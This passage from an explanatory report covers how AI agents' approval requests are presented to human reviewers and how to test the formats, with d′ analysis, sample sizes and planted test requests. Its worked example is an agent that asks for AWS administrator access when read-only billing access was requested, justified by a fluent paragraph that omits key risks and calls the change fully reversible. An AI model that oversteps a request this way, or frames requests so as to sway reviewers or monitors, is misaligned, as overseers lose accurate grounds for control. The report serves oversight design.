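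Anthropic's experience with auto mode supports including the user's words in an approval request. Anthropic tried a version of its automated check that was given only the agent's tool calls. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. A person who sees only a command may make the same mistake, particularly if someone else set the task.

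The entry on reversibility needs two parts, because undoing the permission doesn't undo what somebody did with it. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that removing a role's permissions also affects logins already in use, though the change may take a few minutes. Those logins can otherwise last up to 36 hours. But an administrator can create other users and roles, which would remain after the owner removed Dana's policy.

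The grades in the sources field show where the agent's argument is weak. The agent cites an official page for what the policy permits and a log for the failed test, but nothing for its claim about why the test failed. The "not checked" field lists two quick ways to check that claim. The second works because, as AWS notes, the setting doesn't control access to the cost data APIs. If the role can get the figures through an API but can't open the page, the setting is the likely cause. Administrators can also test a policy with AWS's IAM Policy Simulator.

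The chance of harm is the hardest field to fill in. A small company won't have enough history of its own, but a consultant or insurer might have records from many clients. Suppose these show 3 cases of a stolen or misused administrator login in 600 role-years (a role-year is one role existing for one year). That gives 0.5% a year, although with only three cases the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 1.5%. The \$400,000 would be the owner's estimate of the damage from losing the customer database.

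If access to the bills saves the company \$300 a year, the approval threshold is about 0.07%, so even the lowest rate in that range is too high. The read-only role leaves a stolen login just as likely but limits what a thief could do with it. If that cuts the loss to \$10,000, the threshold rises to about 2.9%, above the whole range. The owner can therefore choose between the two roles without knowing the exact rate.

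If nobody can put a price on the harm, the field could use a severity scale instead. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions used a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 was as bad as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. Deleting the customer database would be at least a 7.

The last option in the decision field follows a recommendation by Salerno and colleagues to let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without this option, the agent might respond to a denial by asking for a slightly different administrator role.

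This example makes the form look better than it is, because whoever filled it in knew about the setting. An agent that had misdiagnosed the failure might have written "No specific objection found" and offered no alternative. The owner could still see from the first three rows that the action went far beyond the request, but wouldn't know how to get Dana access. An agent that did look for an objection would probably find the setting and have no reason to ask for administrator access, which would be better than helping the owner deny a bad request.

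### What a reviewer could learn

Thirty seconds is a realistic reading time, since people typically spent about that long on each decision with the consequence-based screen that Hossain and colleagues tested.

If the request showed only the command, a reviewer who knows AWS would recognize "AdministratorAccess" in a few seconds and should be alarmed to see it attached to a billing role. A reviewer who doesn't know AWS would see a long command and the reassuring name "finance-billing". Given five minutes, either could look up the policy and decide to deny the request. But the command doesn't show that an earlier test failed, so neither would know why the agent requested so much access or what to do instead.

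The fluent paragraph seems more helpful because it explains the agent's reason. After 30 seconds, the reviewer knows that something went wrong and that the agent has a fix. The paragraph includes the word "administrator", but it also includes "widely used" and "fully reversible", and it doesn't mention the customer database or the user's request for read-only access. A reviewer who spent five minutes looking up the policy could discover that the change isn't fully reversible, but they still couldn't tell whether "too restrictive" was a finding or a guess, because the paragraph doesn't link to the test.

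Software can have trouble with this kind of text too. When Anthropic let its automated check read the agent's messages and tool results, the check did worse on real cases of agents going too far. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's own framing more chance to influence the check. Because Anthropic added the messages and tool results at the same time, the result doesn't show how much of the decline came from the messages alone.

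An average reader can read the first three rows of the structured form in about 15 seconds and see that "read-only access to our AWS bills" doesn't match "change or delete anything". The objection and the alternative take about 15 seconds more. The owner could sign in as the root user and check the setting in five minutes, which would probably settle the matter.

### Which fields go first

The form starts with what the user asked for and what would happen, because the reviewer needs to compare them. This also fits how the practitioners studied by Salerno and colleagues reported making these decisions. They considered an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, and the agent's environment. The second row specifies the live account to make that environment clear.

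The objection and the alternative come next because either could change the decision. Sources, assumptions and numbers come after the buttons, but anything that could reverse the decision also appears before them, which is why the unchecked setting is given as the strongest objection.

The full form puts three fields between the statement of the consequence and the buttons, unlike the screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, and this may weaken the statement's effect. A designer could keep the consequence visible beside the buttons while the reviewer scrolls.

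### A short version for low-risk actions

Most actions don't justify 11 fields. Suppose the company requires approval for every change to permissions, and the agent asks to attach the read-only billing policy at the start of the task. The request could be:

- **You asked:** "Give Dana in finance read-only access to our AWS bills."
- **Action and consequence:** Attach AWSBillingReadOnlyAccess to finance-billing. Dana will be able to see invoices, payment methods and tax registrations, but not change them.
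- **Undo:** Remove the policy. Dana will keep anything already downloaded.
- **Decision:** Approve, deny or see details.

This request takes about 15 seconds to read. It still includes a consequence statement because the owner may not have realized that "bills" would include tax registrations. The agent can leave out the numbers because the possible loss is small. It can also leave out the alternative because this is already a narrow policy made for the purpose.

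Software should choose between the short and full forms based on the type of action, because an agent could use the short form to make a risky request look routine. The software should also switch to the full form whenever the log contains an unresolved error or the action permits more than the user asked for. Both conditions apply to the administrator request, so the owner would see all 11 fields.

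## Testing whether a format helps reviewers decide

Nobody has tested the 11-field form, so a company that adopts it can't assume its reviewers will decide better than they did with a plain prompt. It can find out by giving people requests whose right answers it already knows.

### Setting up the comparison

1. Collect a few hundred real requests from the agent's logs, including the routine ones. Have people who know the facts decide which deserved approval, and leave out any they can't agree on.
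2. Make bad requests by changing one thing in some of the good ones, such as the recipient, the contents of a file or the user's original restriction.
3. Generate every format from the same stored facts.
4. Assign reviewers to formats at random and give each a mix of good and bad requests in random order. No reviewer should see both the original and the altered version of a request.
5. Record each answer, how long it took, how confident the reviewer was and which evidence they opened.
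6. Write down how you will analyze the results before you see any.

Step 2 stops people from scoring well with a crude rule. If all of the bad requests and none of the harmless ones involve a payment, a reviewer can get a perfect score by denying every payment. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on matched pairs like these, with 36 attacks and 36 harmless counterparts.

Step 3 separates the effect of the layout from the effect of the facts. If the company's current prompt shows only a command and the new form shows the whole history, an improvement could come from the new layout or from the added facts. The company should then test a third format that puts all the new form's facts into the old layout. This format may do nearly as well as the new form and take much less work to build.

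Leaving out disputed requests makes the test easier than real work, because people disagree most about close decisions. Paying reviewers for correct answers also helps, since the outcomes of their test decisions don't otherwise affect them.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking reviewers which format they prefer or trust is a poor way to tell whether it helps them decide, though it is quicker than testing their decisions. Reviewers who approve a bad request usually don't know they have done so, so they can't take the mistake into account when they rate the screen. Higher trust isn't a good result in itself either, because a reviewer should trust a bad agent less.

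In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people found the conventional prompt the least demanding, but they also approved the most unsafe requests with it. It scored 27.3 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 43.0 for the consequence-based ledger. A low workload score therefore doesn't show that a format helps reviewers decide well.

Reviewers' confidence in each decision is worth recording, but it needs careful analysis. Brier scores for confidence improved from 0.210 with the conventional prompt to 0.143 with the ledger, which Hossain and colleagues describe as better calibration. Much of the improvement probably comes from people being right more often. If everyone had given their group's average accuracy as their confidence, the scores would have been 0.216 and 0.155. So with either interface, people's confidence seems to have been a poor guide to which of their decisions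 were wrong. A simpler check is to compare average confidence in right and wrong approvals, which shows whether reviewers would know when to ask for a second opinion.

### Separating better judgment from added caution

A format can lower unsafe approvals just by making reviewers nervous. Subtracting the approval rate for unsafe requests from the rate for safe ones gives a rough check for this, and signal detection theory offers a better one. In this theory, each request seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who denies everything above some threshold. Unsafe requests seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. A more cautious reviewer has a lower threshold and so denies more requests of both kinds, while a reviewer with better judgment sees the two groups as further apart.

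The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(\text{share of bad requests denied}) + z(\text{share of good requests approved})$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. With the ledger, people denied 75.8% of bad requests and approved 85.8% of good ones, so d′ is 0.70 + 1.07 = 1.77, compared with 0 for deciding by coin toss.

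The last column of the table shows how many good requests people would have approved if they had denied the same share of bad ones just by being more cautious, without judging requests any better than they did with the conventional prompt.

| Interface | Bad requests denied | Good requests approved | d′ | Good approvals with added caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 92% |
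| With exact arguments | 56.7% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 86% |
| Log in time order | 67.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 79% |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 71% |

People became more cautious as the screens showed more, but that doesn't explain the whole pattern. Caution alone would have lowered legitimate approvals by about 21 points by the last row, but they fell by about 6.

If we treat every decision as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in d′ is about −0.02 to 1.06 from the conventional prompt to the ledger, and −0.35 to 0.69 from the log to the ledger. The true intervals are wider, because each person made 12 decisions and the same scenarios came up repeatedly. The fall in unsafe approvals is well established, but it is unclear how much of it came from better judgment.

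The method also assumes that reviewers' impressions of good and bad requests follow bell curves with the same spread. Pooling everyone's answers usually understates d′, because it mixes strict reviewers with lenient ones. Calculating d′ for each person is difficult with so few requests, since a reviewer who denies all six bad ones scores 100%, which makes *z* infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by slightly adjusting scores of 0% and 100%.

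### How many requests a test needs

To compare two unsafe approval rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of bad requests needed per format is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the log's 32.5% and the ledger's 24.2%, the formula gives about 460 for each interface. The study had 120, so it had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Its inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence against the ledger.

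The formula assumes independent decisions. A careless reviewer tends to be careless throughout, so six answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of six people. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of bad requests per reviewer and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's answers. If each reviewer sees six bad requests and *ρ* is 0.1, the test needs 690 bad requests and 115 reviewers per format. The study had 20 reviewers per interface. Having everyone use both formats would reduce the number of reviewers needed, but habits from one format may carry over to the other.

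Legitimate requests need a separate sample-size calculation. Hossain and colleagues couldn't rule out that the ledger lowered approvals of legitimate requests by more than five percentage points compared with the log. If reviewers approved 87.5% of legitimate requests with either format, a test would need nearly 700 of them per format to rule out a drop that large.

A small company can't run a test this large, but it can still detect large differences between formats. Distinguishing the conventional prompt's 55.0% from the ledger's 24.2% would take only about 36 bad requests per format, before the correction.

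### Wrong summaries and rare bad requests

The basic test assumes that everything on the screen is correct. To find out what happens when it isn't, the company can write a wrong consequence statement ("a file of totals") for some bad requests and a true one that leaves out the decisive step for others. It should also show the same requests to other reviewers with the log and no statement. If reviewers approve far more requests with the wrong statement than with only the log, they are relying on the statement instead of checking. The record of which evidence they opened will help confirm this.

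Wrong statements must be rare in the test, or reviewers will learn to distrust every statement. But if reviewers approved bad requests with a wrong statement as often as they approved good requests, the ledger would lose its apparent advantage over the log once only about 13% of bad requests had one. An attacker who knew how to fool the monitor might push the share above 13%.

Bad requests should also be rare in at least one test, and Hossain and colleagues suggest varying the share of bad requests in future studies. But if 1 request in 50 is bad, collecting 460 bad ones takes 23,000 decisions per format, or about 210 hours of reviewing at 33 seconds each. It is more practical to choose the best format in a balanced test and then compare only that one with the current prompt when bad requests are rare. If the gap between those two were as wide as it was between the ledger and the conventional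 prompt, 1,800 decisions per format might be enough. This is a minimum, because the gap may well shrink when people almost never see a bad request.

### Planting test cases in live work

Another way to test a format is to plant known bad requests among the real ones. Airports have long done this with baggage screening. In threat image projection, software inserts an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. This is typically done for 1–4% of bags.

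In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million planted threat images seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The odds of passing a covert test were about 1.5 times higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the planted images. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Planted cases are therefore better for comparing people or formats than for estimating how many real threats get through.

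Individual screeners' scores took a long time to become reliable. Each screener had to see roughly 100 planted images before reliability reached 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. In the last six months, the number rose to 189 because most screeners were by then scoring above 90%, so their scores differed less. They may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year.

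If approvals were similar, a reviewer who answered 20 requests a day, 2% of them planted, would need about a year to see 100 planted requests. That is too slow to rank individual reviewers well, but planted requests are a good way to compare formats because results can be pooled across reviewers. With 200 such reviewers split evenly between two formats, each format would reach 460 planted requests in about 12 working days.

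Planted cases may also help people notice real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students search displays of letters for a T or an O. Adding displays that always contained one of the two raised detection in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, without more false alarms. Detection rose by about 8 points for the letter planted more often and by 3 points for the other, though the smaller gain could have been chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain these differences.

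Planting only mass deletions may therefore not help a company's reviewers spot data leaks. The effect could also be much smaller at work, because the planted displays in the letter experiments raised the share with a target from 20% to 40%, a far bigger change than planting 2% of requests. Becker and colleagues cite some evidence from real airports, where detection rose at those that had adopted the system compared with those that hadn't.

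#### Making them realistic

Some planted items look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and 34% showed a visual flaw or an implausible scene. One bomb appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners also described guns lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave them. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag.

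The same researchers later measured how much this matters in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). In a simulated task with 83 screeners, items at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to spot, but this raised overall detection by only about one percentage point. Simple surroundings mattered much more, as detection was about 10 points lower when the researchers left out images of uncluttered bags.

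The best starting point for a planted approval request is a real request from a long, messy task, with one detail changed. The request would look fake if it named a project nobody was working on or came with a suspiciously short log. The changed detail should be about as hard to spot as a real problem, so "delete all production data" would be too obvious. The company should also replace its planted requests regularly, because reviewers will tell each other about them.

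#### Keeping them harmless

The software must ensure that a planted request can't execute, whatever the reviewer answers. Clicking "always allow" on one must not create a standing permission. The agent shouldn't see the answer, since a denial could make it abandon a good plan. The answer also must not become training data.

At airports, the system tells screeners immediately when they have found a planted item, and they then inspect the bag again without it. An approval system should likewise reveal the test after the reviewer answers, then present the original request for a separate decision. Urgent requests should be exempt because the extra step would delay them.

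Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever meet planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted item. An approval screen should therefore never use "this is not a test" as reassurance, because a reviewer who has just denied a real request might read those words and go back and approve it.

The company should tell reviewers that it plants requests, but not when. It should be careful about penalizing reviewers based on the results. The airport's system had no usable false-alarm rate, and a reviewer judged only on planted bad requests can avoid penalties by denying everything. The company could check for this by auditing a sample of the real requests that reviewers denied.

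### Scoring requests with a rubric

Having people score requests against a list of criteria, without testing anyone's decisions, takes less work. US intelligence agencies do this with analysts' reports, using a rubric based on the ODNI's analytic standards. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) examined whether different people give the same report the same score. Fifteen raters with experience of marking essays had two hours of training and practice, then scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems.

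The reliability of a single rater's scores was only 0.37, so most of the variation came from the rater or from chance. The average of three raters had a reliability of 0.61, which counts as good by a common convention, and the average of all 15 had a reliability of 0.90. This fits a standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* scores, when a single score has reliability *r*:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

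With *r* = 0.366, it predicts 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for 15. A company that wanted 0.8 would need about seven raters.

Removing a bad criterion can help as much as adding raters. Raters disagreed most about whether a report used visual information effectively, a criterion that had little to do with these problems. With that criterion removed, three raters reached 0.76, about the same as six raters using the full rubric. Raters also complained that some criteria covered several things at once, and that the rubric rewarded including a feature regardless of its quality. One said it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information".

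An approval request could get high marks in the same way, with a neat "Evidence against" field that contains nothing useful. It is therefore better to ask "Does the request mention every unresolved error in the log?" than "Does the request present contrary evidence?", and software can do much of that check. Each criterion should cover one thing, and at least three people should score each request separately before anyone averages the results, so that one person's score doesn't decide whether a format goes into use.

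Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the rubric measures the right thing, because raters can agree on a score for a feature that doesn't help anyone decide. Marcoci and colleagues didn't test whether high-scoring reports reached more accurate conclusions. A company can check the rubric by scoring formats it has already tested on reviewers. If the formats with the highest scores don't also have the highest d′, it should change the rubric.
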